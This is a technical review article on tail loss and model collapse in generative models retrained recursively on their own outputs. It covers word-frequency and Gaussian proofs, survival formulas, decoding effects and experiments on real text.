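# Tail loss in generative models trained recursively on their own outputs

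## What tail loss is and how a self-training loop is set up

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples (texts, pictures, molecules) and produces new ones of the same kind. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines it in terms of probability. The examples come from an unknown distribution, training adjusts the parameters of a second distribution until it is close to the first, and the model generates new examples by sampling from the second. Developers can use those samples to train another model, and that model's samples to train a third. Over such rounds, rare words, facts, image types and events tend to disappear first. Tail loss is the fall, from round to round, in the probability or number of rare outcomes that a model can produce. It is one of several failures called "model collapse", though researchers disagree about which of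 them the term should cover.

Work on the subject took shape in two 2023 preprints. In May, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Curse of Recursion* that the tails of the original data vanish when models learn from generated data. They first titled the paper *Model Dementia*, but dropped the name after readers objected that it trivialised the medical condition. They replaced it with "model collapse", adapted from "mode collapse", an older fault of some image models. The preprint became *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature* on 24 July 2024 and is the source of most of the vocabulary below. On 4 July 2023, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) described loops of image models in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They called the resulting decline Model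 Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. The conference version followed in 2024.

### Distribution, tail and support

A simple language model can be a table of word frequencies. If "heron" occurs five times in a corpus of a thousand words, the model gives it a probability of 0.005. The model produces text by drawing words at random with these probabilities. The support of this distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability, which here is every word in the corpus. The tail is the set of outcomes that each have low probability.

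How improbable an outcome must be to count as part of the tail is a matter of choice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define the tail only informally, as real data with low probability. Shumailov and colleagues offer a threshold of 1/M for a sample of M draws, since an outcome with a probability below that appears less than once on average. By that measure, "heron" is at risk in a sample of a hundred words but safe in a sample of a thousand.

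The table now produces a thousand new words. On average five of them are "heron", but the count varies, and the chance of getting none is 0.995 to the power 1,000, or about 0.7%. If only one appears, a table fitted to the new text puts "heron" at 0.001, and the chance that the next thousand words contain none rises to 37%. Once the count reaches zero, "heron" has left the support, and no later table that relies on this text alone can bring it back. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) study this word-frequency case and say that a model forgets a word when the word's estimated probability goes to zero.

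A large language model computes a probability for every possible next word given the words before it, and the usual last step of that computation makes every probability greater than zero. Its support therefore does not shrink, unlike the table's. Nor does the support of a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is the whole number line however narrow the curve becomes. For such models, tail loss means that rare outcomes become so improbable that no sample of realistic size contains them.

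### The loop

One generation is one round of the loop: train a model, sample a dataset from it, pass the dataset on. Shumailov and colleagues write the general case as follows. Generation i has a dataset whose items follow a distribution $p_i$, and $p_0$ is the original distribution. Training on the dataset yields an estimate, $p_{\theta_{i+1}}$. The items of the next dataset then come from a mixture:

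$$p_{i+1} = \alpha_i\, p_{\theta_{i+1}} + \beta_i\, p_i + \gamma_i\, p_0$$

The three proportions are non-negative and add up to 1. Alpha is the share of the new corpus that comes from the new model's output, beta the share from the previous generation's data, and gamma the share from the original data. With values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a new corpus of a thousand words holds roughly 700 words from the new model, 200 from the previous generation and 100 from the original source. If the new model has lost "heron", and the word's probability was 0.001 in the previous generation's data and 0.005 in the original data, its probability in the next corpus is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0007. The word can always return as long as gamma stays above zero.

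In the replacement loop, each model trains only on data from the model just before it. Shumailov and colleagues state that their mathematical examples set alpha and gamma to zero. Read literally, that leaves beta at 1, so the loop would redraw the old data without ever using the new model. In their Gaussian calculation, however, every sample comes from the newly fitted model, which corresponds to an alpha of 1 with beta and gamma at zero. The paper's phrase "data only from a single step" fits the calculation, so the printed condition looks like a slip.

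In the accumulation loop, each model trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data produced so far. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proposed this setup in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* as the more realistic case, because training sets grow over time. Meta, for example, trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. If every synthetic batch is as large as the original corpus, the original makes up half of the data after one batch and a tenth after nine. The five occurrences of "heron" stay in the data, so after nine batches a frequency table still gives the word a probability of at least 5/10,000. A neural network might give it a lower probability, because it need not reproduce the frequencies in its training data.

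Alemohammad and colleagues classify these loops a little differently. Their fully synthetic loop resembles the replacement loop, except that a model may also train on output from models more than one generation back. Their synthetic augmentation loop adds synthetic data to a fixed set of real data, and their fresh data loop adds newly collected real data at every generation.

### Early and late collapse, and three sources of error

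Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tails. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that has little in common with the original, often with much smaller variance. The preprint's account of late collapse also included the model entangling different modes, or merging separate peaks of the data. No numerical boundary divides the stages, so the precision of a report of "early collapse" depends on the measure used.

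Shumailov et al. trace both early and late model collapse to errors that compound over the generations. They treat sampling error, which they call "statistical approximation error", as the primary source. It comes from drawing a finite number of samples. For example, a sample of a thousand words may happen not to include "heron". The error shrinks as the number of samples grows but disappears only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Even with ten million draws from a Gaussian with a true mean of 0, they estimated a mean of about 0.00025.

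Expressivity error arises when the model family cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to two separate clusters can peak in the empty space between them, even with infinite data. Without the other errors, this damage happens only once, because the next generation fits a Gaussian to data that are already Gaussian and reproduces their distribution.

Learning error comes from the training procedure, for instance from a bias in the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters or from the objective it optimises. The *Nature* paper calls this "functional approximation error". The preprint listed only two sources of error and used that name for limited expressiveness. A toy example in *ForTIFAI* (2025) mimics a faulty procedure by adding random noise to the usual estimates of a Gaussian's mean and variance. Over repeated generations, the tails disappeared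 much faster than they did without the noise.

### Rules for drawing text

All of this assumes that the next dataset consists of faithful draws from the model. In practice developers often use truncated decoding, that is, generation rules that favour likely outputs:

- Top-k keeps only the k most probable next words at each step, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities together reach p, and draws from that set.
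- Temperature divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, so that a value below 1 makes likely words likelier still.
- Beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel, keeps those with the highest overall probability at each step, and returns the best one.

Top-k and top-p sampling set a rare word's probability to zero whenever it falls outside the cutoff. A low temperature keeps its probability above zero but reduces it. At a temperature of 0.5, a word that was one-tenth as likely as another becomes one-hundredth as likely. Standard beam search is deterministic, so a word that never belongs to a high-scoring text never appears. Image models have comparable methods, which Alemohammad and colleagues put on a common scale called sampling bias, from 1 (faithful draws from the model's distribution) down to 0 (only the most typical outputs).

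A decoding rule that favors likely outputs removes rare ones, even if the model is perfect and was trained on unlimited data. None of the three error sources in the *Nature* paper's theory covers this effect. The paper's language-model experiment used beam search with five candidates, so its results mix the effect of the decoding rule with those three errors.

### Measuring tail loss

The most direct measure of tail loss is a count of the distinct items that survive, whether words, facts or n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). The count depends heavily on sample size. A word to which the model still gives a probability of 0.0005 will be missing from 61% of thousand-word samples. Errors can also inflate the count. Gerstgrasser and colleagues print a story from the eighth round of a replacement loop that contains "possibilitant" and "lovedk", which a simple count would include as new words.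 A reliable count includes only items that occur in the original data and uses a fixed sample size.

One can instead add up the probability beyond some threshold or in some rare category, but this total may hold steady even as individual items disappear. Suppose a hundred words each occur once in the thousand-word corpus, making up 10% of it. After one generation, about 37 of them are gone on average, yet the group's expected share is still 10% because gains among the remaining words offset the losses. A category can even grow while losing its most typical members. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing and accessories. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the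 most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The researchers attribute this to noise added to synthetic data between rounds, which can push ordinary items into the rare category while scattering the category's own members away from their typical form.

Image models are usually evaluated on precision, the share of generated images that look real, and recall, the share of real variety that the model covers. Recall is the more relevant measure for tail loss, but it is insensitive to small groups. If a group makes up 0.5% of the real images, its disappearance can lower recall by at most half a percentage point. Recall also falls when images of every kind get worse. In the loops that Alemohammad and colleagues ran without sampling bias, for example, precision and recall dropped together. A fall in recall is better evidence of lost variety when precision does not fall too.

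Perplexity histograms are the hardest to interpret. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text; a value of 34 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. Shumailov and colleagues scored the text of each generation with the first model, which was trained on real data, and plotted the scores. Most of the scores moved lower, so later models wrote more text that the first model rated as likely. A long tail of very high scores also appeared, but it consists largely of accumulated errors and is unrelated to the tail of human language. The shift towards lower scores fits tail loss, but repetitive phrasing would produce it too, and the plot does not show which rare words or facts went missing. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these results suggest no collapse if collapse is defined as vanishing tails. That seems too strong,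 since the histogram does not count rare items.

### Average error and mode collapse

Much of the literature measures average error on real test data rather than rare items or variety. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) distinguishes this work from studies of how the generated data degenerate, for example through shrinking variance. Schaeffer and colleagues use "population risk" for the expected loss over the whole real distribution and "tail risk" for the expected loss on rare data only. Tail risk can rise sharply while population risk barely changes, because rare data contribute so little to the average. For example, if words that make up 0.5% of a text become ten times less probable under the model, and the freed probability goes to all other words in proportion, a perplexity of 34 rises to about 34.2. A noisy experiment could easily miss that increase.

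When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of human faces in an accumulation loop, test error rose far more slowly than under replacement, but the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories. A model can also move away from the original distribution for reasons other than tail loss. When a Gaussian is repeatedly fitted to its own samples, its expected distance from the original grows without limit, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this happens because the mean wanders. The tails also vanish, but their loss does not cause the growth in distance.

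Model collapse takes its name from mode collapse, an older fault that can occur without a loop. Mode collapse is best known from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. The generator sometimes produces only a few outputs that pass as real and leaves out the rest of the variety in the data. This can happen in a single training run on purely real images. If the first model in a loop has this fault, its successor trains on a narrow dataset, and anyone who compares only the last generation with the real data would blame the loop for variety that was missing from the start. Comparing later generations with a model trained once on the original data avoids this mistake.

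## Proofs for word counts: how finite samples lose rare items

The word-frequency table is the easiest generative model to analyse, because sampling error is the only error it can make. A table can represent any distribution over its words, and fitting one is just counting. Consider a replacement loop in which every generation has M words, each an independent draw from the table of the generation before. Let $N_k$ be the number of times that one particular word occurs in generation k. Each of the next M draws produces the word with probability $N_k/M$, so

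$$N_{k+1} \sim \text{Binomial}(M,\; N_k/M).$$

This recursion leaves out word order and meaning, and treats every other word in the vocabulary as "some other word". Most of the proofs below start from it or a close variant.

### Every run ends with a single word

A count of zero is an absorbing state, meaning one that the process can enter but never leave. A count of M is another, since the word then fills the whole corpus. From any count in between, each new generation has some chance of moving directly to 0 or M, so the count eventually reaches one of them. This is true of every word in the vocabulary, and the counts can't all be zero, so one word eventually fills the corpus. Shumailov and colleagues describe the end point as a delta function, a distribution with all its probability on one outcome. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call it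 total collapse and prove that it happens for the word that follows a fixed context.

A word with an initial frequency of q eventually takes over the whole sample with probability q and disappears with probability 1 − q. Its expected count in the next generation is M times $N_k/M$, which is its present count, so its expected frequency is still q after any number of generations. Since the frequency eventually reaches either 1 or 0, its expected value can stay at q only if it reaches 1 with probability q. Suresh and colleagues prove this more directly. They write the loss probability at each count as a weighted average of the loss probabilities at all possible next counts, and then check that (M − i)/M, for a count of i, solves the equations.

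The probability that the word is eventually lost, 1 − q, differs from the probability that it is missing from the very next generation, (1 − q)^M. The *Nature* paper explains 1 − q as the probability of "sampling no data at some generation", which is correct only if "some generation" covers the entire future of the loop. For "heron", the probability of loss is 0.7% in the next generation and 99.5% eventually.

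A word's chance of disappearing in one step falls steeply as its count rises, from about 37% for a word that occurs once to 14% for one that occurs twice and 5% for one that occurs three times. The chance of eventual loss barely differs between rare and common words. Even "the", which makes up roughly 6% of English text, would eventually disappear in 94% of runs. The theorem about the end state is therefore a poor guide to tail loss, because rare words differ from common ones mainly in how soon they disappear.

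### The average frequency does not change

Sampling error leaves a rare word's frequency unchanged on average. Suppose ten thousand copies of the loop start from the same thousand-word corpus, in which "heron" has a frequency of 0.005. Eventually the word vanishes from about 9,950 copies and fills the other 50, so its average frequency across all the copies is still about 0.005. Suresh and colleagues plot a smaller version with 25 runs, 100 draws per generation and an initial frequency of 0.2, and the frequency drifts to zero or one in every run.

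Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, gives the variance of a word's frequency in the next generation as q(1 − q)/M under full replacement. For "heron" in a thousand-word corpus, the standard deviation is 0.0022, nearly half of the word's own frequency. For "the", it is larger in absolute terms (0.0075) but only an eighth of the word's frequency. The expected change is zero for both words, but "heron" is far fewer standard deviations from a frequency of zero, at which a word is lost.

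Seddik and colleagues write that the probabilities of unlikely words decrease as the model converges, and they take this as formal support for early collapse. These probabilities do decrease in most runs, but not on average over runs, because every model in the loop is unbiased, as they note. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that an estimated mean also stays unbiased when real and synthetic data are mixed in any proportion, though its variance depends heavily on that proportion.

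Geneticists have studied this recursion for about a century as the Wright-Fisher model. There the M words are M copies of a gene, the distinct words are the gene's variants (alleles), and each generation consists of random copies of the one before. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) summarises the basic model as having neither selection nor mutation, with one allele eventually taking over in a finite population. Riis proves that the match is exact for a table of single words under full replacement. Geneticists call the process genetic drift. In the text version, nothing in the loop disfavours "heron", but the word can still be lost by chance, and the loop cannot bring it back.

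### How many generations a rare word lasts

Suresh and colleagues worked out the timing. If a word occurs λ times in the original corpus, the probability that it is still present after k generations is approximately

$$1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \qquad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

The formula is easier to follow if the sampling is pictured as a family tree. Drawing a word from a frequency table is the same as picking a random position in the old corpus and copying the word there, so every occurrence in the new corpus has one parent in the old one. In a large corpus, the number of times each occurrence is copied follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so the probability that it is never copied is $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

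Let s be the probability that the line descending from one occurrence lasts k generations. For the line to last k + 1 generations, at least one of the first copies must start a line that lasts k. The number of copies that do so is Poisson with mean s, so the probability of at least one is $1 - e^{-s}$. The same rule gives each g from the previous one, and $g_k$ is the probability that a single line lasts k − 1 generations. A word with λ occurrences starts with λ lines and disappears only when all of them have died out.

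Working through the recursion gives $g_2$ = 0.632, $g_3$ = 0.469 and, after a few more steps, $g_{10}$ = 0.172. The survival probabilities follow:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Present after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 58% | 9% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 97% | 32% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The formula is exact if the size of each corpus is a Poisson variable. For a corpus of fixed size, it is a lower bound, and Suresh and colleagues also prove an upper bound. By these bounds, a word that occurs once in a thousand words has between a 15.8% and an 18.6% chance of surviving ten generations.

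Suresh and colleagues also show that $g_k$ always lies between 1/k and 3/k. For large k it approaches 2/k, so a word's lifetime grows in proportion to its count. A word with 20 occurrences has an even chance of lasting about 55 generations, and a word with 100 occurrences about 285. They also find that the time a Gaussian takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. They conclude that language models could take a very large number of rounds to forget relatively frequent words and phrases, if their training comes close to this kind of fitting.

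Few of the surviving words are still rare. The average count of words that started with one occurrence stays at 1 if lost words count as zero, so the 16% that last ten generations must by then average about 6 occurrences. Someone who looked only at the remaining words would find them well supported by the data and see no sign that the other five-sixths had been lost.

Corpus size enters the formula only through the word's count. With ten times as much text from the same source, each word occurs about ten times as often and lasts roughly ten times as long. But the larger corpus also includes words that the smaller one missed, and many of those occur only once. They have the same 37% chance of being lost in the first round as any other word that occurs once. With more data, the vulnerable words are therefore rarer ones, further out in the tail.

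### Total collapse takes much longer

Seddik and colleagues study a later event, the moment when only one word is left. Their main quantity is the probability that two independent draws from the table give the same word, which they write as S. Two draws from the table of generation m + 1 hit the very same position in its corpus with probability 1/M, and then they must agree. Otherwise they amount to two independent draws from the previous model. The probability that two draws differ therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/M per generation:

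$$1 - S_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^m (1 - S_0).$$

With a thousand words per generation, this probability falls by about 1% over ten generations, while about 84% of the words that occurred once disappear. An index of variety that weights words by frequency, as this one does, would barely change even as most of the tail disappeared.

Seddik and colleagues use the formula to derive bounds on the expected time to total collapse. The lower bound grows in proportion to M and the upper bound in proportion to M squared. For a corpus of a thousand words with a large vocabulary and a starting value of 0.01 for S, the bounds are roughly 990 and 989,000 generations. The true time is near the lower bound. In their simulations, with up to 600 possible words and between 10 and 400 samples per generation, the average time grew about linearly with the sample size. Population genetics has a similar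 linear result, since a Wright-Fisher population of M gene copies takes about 2M generations on average before all of them descend from a single ancestor.

The bounds are much less useful for predicting whether one rare word survives. Suresh and colleagues apply Seddik and colleagues' theorem to the case with two outcomes (this word or any other word). The resulting bounds on the probability that a word occurring once in a thousand remains after ten generations are 0.4% and 198%. The upper bound rules nothing out, whereas the survival formula gives a probability of about 16%. The two papers are consistent, but only Suresh and colleagues' paper has a result about tails.

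Still, total collapse can come quickly for a single context. A language model learns a separate distribution for what follows each string of words, and Seddik and colleagues point out that the number of examples per context may be small even when the corpus is large. If a context occurs 20 times, M is 20 for that context, and its continuations could narrow to one within a few dozen generations. Their proof keeps the number of examples per context fixed, but in a real loop the model also generates the contexts, so that number can grow or fall to zero.

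All of these results concern plain counting, so they leave open whether another way of estimating the frequencies could do better. *Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) addresses this question with minimax bounds, which limit the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee. Its main setting is a corpus that receives both real and synthetic samples, without labels to distinguish them, but it also proves a lower bound on the error in the replacement loop that holds for every estimation method. That bound applies to error over the whole distribution, so it does not show how many rare words a better method could save.

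### Tests on real text

Words in real text depend on one another, so it isn't obvious that the survival formula, which assumes independent draws, should work there. Suresh and colleagues tested it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They generated a million tokens per generation, ran the loop five times and tracked the share of the vocabulary that survived. The bounds stayed close to the measured values even for the higher-order models, although the proof covers only single-word tables. At this corpus size, a guarantee about total collapse would apply on a timescale on the order of a million generations.

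Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran a stricter check with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. The texts were Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 tokens per generation, twelve generations and five runs each. Le counted how many rare words, defined as those outside the thousand most frequent, were still present, and compared the result with a simulation that ignores the trigram model and redraws words from the previous corpus's counts, with no adjustable parameters. On Darwin, 20% of the rare words survived, and the simulation gave 20%. On Melville, both figures were 18%. These figures are also plausible under the survival formula, which gives a word that occurs once a 14% chance of lasting twelve generations and a word that occurs twice a 25% chance.

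So context made almost no difference to the loss of single words, but it does matter for phrases. Riis ran trigram loops on the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Darwin, also for twelve generations with full replacement. Between 41% and 47% of the original vocabulary survived, but only 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. A three-word sequence is rarer than any of its words, and most occur very few times in any corpus, so a loop can keep a word while losing most of the phrases it appeared in.

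Tail loss in these experiments affected rare items regardless of their quality. When Riis added rare misspellings to the Austen corpus, resampling made them rarer and the standard spellings more common, but rare correct words also declined. Riis therefore prefers to call the result "concentration", because whether it counts as damage depends on what was in the tail.

### When an unseen word keeps some probability

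The absorption proof requires a word with no occurrences to get a probability of exactly zero. Frequency tables meet this requirement, but neural language models give unseen words some probability. Seddik and colleagues use a softmax classifier, the same kind of final step as in a large language model, but give each context its own separate weights. Minimising the training loss then reproduces the raw frequencies, including the zeros. A softmax reaches zero only when some weights go to infinity, so the zeros describe the limit of training. A real network stops training before that limit, and it shares weights between contexts.

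Smoothing plays the role of mutation in genetics, because it lets a lost variant come back. Suppose a frequency table for 5,000 words sets aside 1% of its probability and spreads it evenly over all of them. An unseen word then has a probability of 0.000002. In a corpus of a thousand words, it reappears about once in 500 generations and usually vanishes again soon afterwards. Zero is no longer absorbing, so the proof of permanent loss fails. But a word's average frequency is no longer constant either. It moves 1% of the way towards 1/5,000 in every generation, so in the long run "the" and "heron" would be equally common on average, and the table would no longer show which words were originally rare.

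N-gram models often use a subtler method called back-off, which uses a shorter context when the full one has never occurred. Riis notes that a lost phrase can then return through the shorter context, but that many other continuations share that context, so the text becomes more generic.

Shumailov and colleagues anticipate the objection by noting that computers store a model's parameters with finite precision, so the loop again moves among finitely many states. Sampling noise keeps the loop moving between states unless the model produces a single outcome with certainty. They conclude that the loop must reach such a state "as long as the model parameterization allows for delta functions".

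The first part of this argument holds up. Finite precision can even produce probabilities of exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens to any word whose score is more than about 104 below the top score. But the argument's condition, that some parameter setting gives a one-outcome model, is too weak. That state is absorbing only if training on the one outcome also leads back to the same model. Early stopping, regularisation or a fresh start from pretrained weights can each prevent this, and the paper's language-model experiment restarts from a pretrained model in each generation. A finite process may have no absorbing state, in which case it keeps moving between states indefinitely.

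Even where its demanding condition is met, the finite-precision argument doesn't establish how long collapse would take. Total collapse of a frequency table already takes a number of generations on the order of the sample size, and a neural network has vastly more possible states. The argument is a reasonable reply about the distant end state, but it has little bearing on tail loss over five or ten generations, which does not depend on exact zeros.

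Unlike a frequency table, a neural model gives some probability to strings it has not seen, and the practical effect depends on which strings receive it. Two neural networks in Le's experiments departed from the word-count prediction in opposite directions. The first was a small transformer that generates text one character at a time, retrained from scratch on 60,000 characters of Darwin in each generation. After six generations, only 4% of the rare words were left, compared with the roughly 24% that the survival formula predicts for words that occur once. The model could in principle spell any word, but it misspelled most of the rare ones in the first generation, so the probability it gave to unseen strings went largely to non-words.

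The second was OPT-125m, the small Meta language model that Shumailov and colleagues also used. In each generation, Le fine-tuned it from its original pretrained weights and sampled at a temperature of 1, without human-written prompts. After the first generation it had kept 75% of the rare words, slightly less than the 78% predicted from resampling alone. After ten generations it had kept 59%, compared with a predicted 33%.

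Le attributes the difference to the pretrained weights, which hold vocabulary from a much larger body of human text. Every generation starts from them. A further experiment supports this explanation, using abstracts of research papers written after OPT's pretraining, with 30% fresh human text in each generation. When each model started from the pretrained weights, the geometric mean probability of rare words was about 1.6 times lower than in a model trained entirely on fresh text. When each model instead continued from its predecessor's weights, the factor was about 2.3 and still rising. OPT's resistance to tail loss therefore came at least partly from pretrained weights that no generation of synthetic text had altered.

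## Proofs and simulations for Gaussians and Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian keeps every outcome in its support, whereas a table of word probabilities loses a rare word when a sample misses it. The mean and variance determine all of the Gaussian's probabilities, and its tails thin only when the fitted variance falls. Tail loss in a Gaussian therefore depends on how repeated fitting changes the variance.

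### The theorem in *Nature*

Theorem 3.1 of Shumailov and colleagues describes a replacement loop with a fixed sample size M. The original data may follow any distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$, provided that the first sample has some variance. Each generation fits a Gaussian to its data with the unbiased formulas, which divide the sum of squared deviations by M − 1 instead of M. The next dataset is M fresh draws from that Gaussian. As the number of generations k grows,

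$$\Sigma_k \to 0 \ \text{ almost surely}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k),\, \mathcal{D}_0\big)\right] \to \infty .$$

"Almost surely" means with probability 1. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand of the same total weight, $W_2^2$ is the smallest possible average squared distance that the grains must travel to turn one heap into the other. For two Gaussians in one dimension it has a simple form:

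$$W_2^2 = (\mu_a - \mu_b)^2 + (\sigma_a - \sigma_b)^2 .$$

The unbounded growth comes from random changes in the mean. Each new mean differs from the last by a random amount with variance $\sigma_k^2/M$. With unbiased estimates, the expected squared displacement after $k$ generations is $k\sigma_0^2/M$.

Shumailov and colleagues' conclusion that the model diverges arbitrarily far from the original holds for the average over many runs. Within a single run, the mean moves in smaller steps as the standard deviation shrinks, and Suresh and colleagues show that the mean settles at a finite value. For large M, its final displacement in units of $\sigma_0$ follows a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with tails heavy enough to make its variance infinite. Half of all runs end within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the starting point, and one in twenty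 ends more than 4.3 away.

### Why the variance shrinks when its average does not

For M draws from a Gaussian, the sum of squared deviations from the sample mean, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of M − 1 squared standard normal variables, and its mean is M − 1. Suresh and colleagues therefore write the loop as

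$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2 \cdot \frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}.$$

The random factor averages exactly 1, so the expected variance never changes. But the factors multiply, and a product of factors that average 1 usually shrinks. If a factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, one of each gives 0.99. Over many generations the average of the factor's logarithm decides the outcome. It is always negative here, and for reasonably large samples it is close to −1/(M − 1). The standard deviation in a typical run is then about

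$$\sigma_k \approx \sigma_0 \exp\left(-\frac{k}{2(M-1)}\right).$$

With M = 100 samples per generation, the median standard deviation across runs shrinks by about half a per cent per generation and falls to a tenth of its original value after about 455 generations. By then, about two-thirds of runs have a standard deviation between 2% and 46% of the original, and about 6% have one larger than the original. These few wide runs keep the average variance across runs constant.

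Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, simulated this split with 10,000 runs of 100 samples per generation, a true variance of 1 and a known mean. The share of runs with a variance of 0.05 or less rose from about 10% after 100 generations to over 70% after 500. Yet the average squared error of the variance exceeded 12,000 after 500 generations. Most of that error came from a single run whose variance was above 10,000, which added at least 10,000 to the average. For tail loss, Xu and colleagues seem right to argue that the probability of collapse is a better guide than the average error, since developers of large language models see the result of only one sequence of training runs.

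Suresh and colleagues also bound the speed of collapse. For M of at least 3,

$$\Pr(\sigma_k > \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon} \exp\left(-\frac{k}{4M-1}\right).$$

The proof takes the square root of the recursion. The square root of the random factor has a mean below 1, so the expected standard deviation falls by at least a fixed proportion in each generation. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the standard deviation exceeds a threshold is at most its expected value divided by that threshold. This bound is loose. With M = 100 and a threshold of a tenth of the original standard deviation, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about generation 920. It guarantees a 95% chance that the standard deviation has fallen below the threshold only after about 2,100 generations, whereas the recursion itself reaches that probability after roughly 1,300. Suresh and colleagues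 describe the gap between their bound and the exact time as an open problem.

The results above use the unbiased variance estimator. Maximum likelihood divides by M instead of M − 1, which underestimates the variance by 1% when M = 100. This bias recurs in every generation and doubles the typical rate of shrinkage, so the standard deviation falls to a tenth of its initial value after about 230 generations. Because the average variance now falls too, the mean takes smaller steps, and the expected squared distance $W_2^2$ levels off at about $2\sigma_0^2$ instead of diverging.

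The theorem also covers data with several variables, where the loss can be much faster. The variance along any fixed direction follows the same recursion, but sampling error also creates correlations absent from the original data, and these flatten the cloud of points. With ten variables and M = 100, the geometric mean of the standard deviations along the cloud's own principal axes falls to a tenth of its original value after about 80 generations, compared with 455 for a single variable. Many of the outcomes that disappear early are unusual combinations of values that are each still common on their own.

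### Rare events thin out first

A Gaussian's density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. When the standard deviation shrinks, every outcome away from the centre moves outwards on that scale, and the cost is greatest for outcomes that were already far out. Suppose that the standard deviation falls by 20%, which takes about 44 generations in a typical run with M = 100, and that the mean stays put:

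| Distance from the mean, in original standard deviations | Original probability | After a 20% fall | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 32% | 21% | by a third |
| More than 2 | 4.6% | 1.2% | about 4-fold |
| More than 3 | 0.27% | 0.018% | about 15-fold |
| More than 4 | 0.0063% | 0.00006% | about 110-fold |

A sample of 100 draws from the original Gaussian has a 24% chance of containing at least one value more than three standard deviations from the mean. With the same cutoff, the chance is 1.8% for 100 draws from the narrower Gaussian. The average loss on real data changes little. The narrower Gaussian's average log-loss on the original distribution is only 0.06 higher, equivalent to a 6% rise in perplexity.

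In most runs the mean also moves, so one tail shrinks more than the other. The mean often moves by half an original standard deviation within 44 generations. If it moves upwards by that much, the probability of a value more than three original standard deviations above the original mean falls from 0.135% to only 0.09%, while the probability of a value equally far below it falls to 0.0006%. Pooling the two tails would show a threefold reduction and hide the near-total loss of the lower one.

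Unlike in the word tables of the previous section, where a rare word's survival depended on its own count, a rare outcome under a fitted Gaussian becomes more or less likely together with all others at a similar distance from the mean, whether or not any sample ever contained it. It can also recover, because a later sample may by chance have a larger variance. The fitted variance never reaches exactly zero in a finite number of generations, so no outcome is permanently lost, although in most runs recovery becomes less and less likely.

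### Two symmetric components

A Gaussian has a single peak, whereas real data often form clusters. A Gaussian mixture represents each cluster by a Gaussian of its own, called a component, and gives each component a weight. Suresh and colleagues study the simplest case, in which half of the data comes from a Gaussian centred at −μ and half from one centred at μ, with the same standard deviation σ. The fitting procedure doesn't know which component produced a given point. Its maximum-likelihood estimates satisfy

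$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i \tanh\frac{x_i}{\alpha}, \qquad \hat\mu^2 + \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\hat\mu}.$$

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. A point far from zero clearly belongs to one component and counts almost fully towards μ, while a point near zero could belong to either and counts for little. The second equation divides the sample's total spread between the separation of the components and their width, so if the estimated width is too small, the estimated separation must be too large.

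The tanh terms prevented Suresh and colleagues from finding a useful bound on the fitted variance. They replaced the estimator with an approximation that has an explicit formula, and for that version they prove

$$\Pr(\sigma_k > \epsilon) \le \frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\exp\left(-\frac{k}{4M}\right),$$

nearly the same rate as for one Gaussian. Each component shrinks to a point, while its distance from zero settles at a constant. For exact maximum likelihood they have only simulations, with 10 or 15 samples per generation, and they leave the proof to future work.

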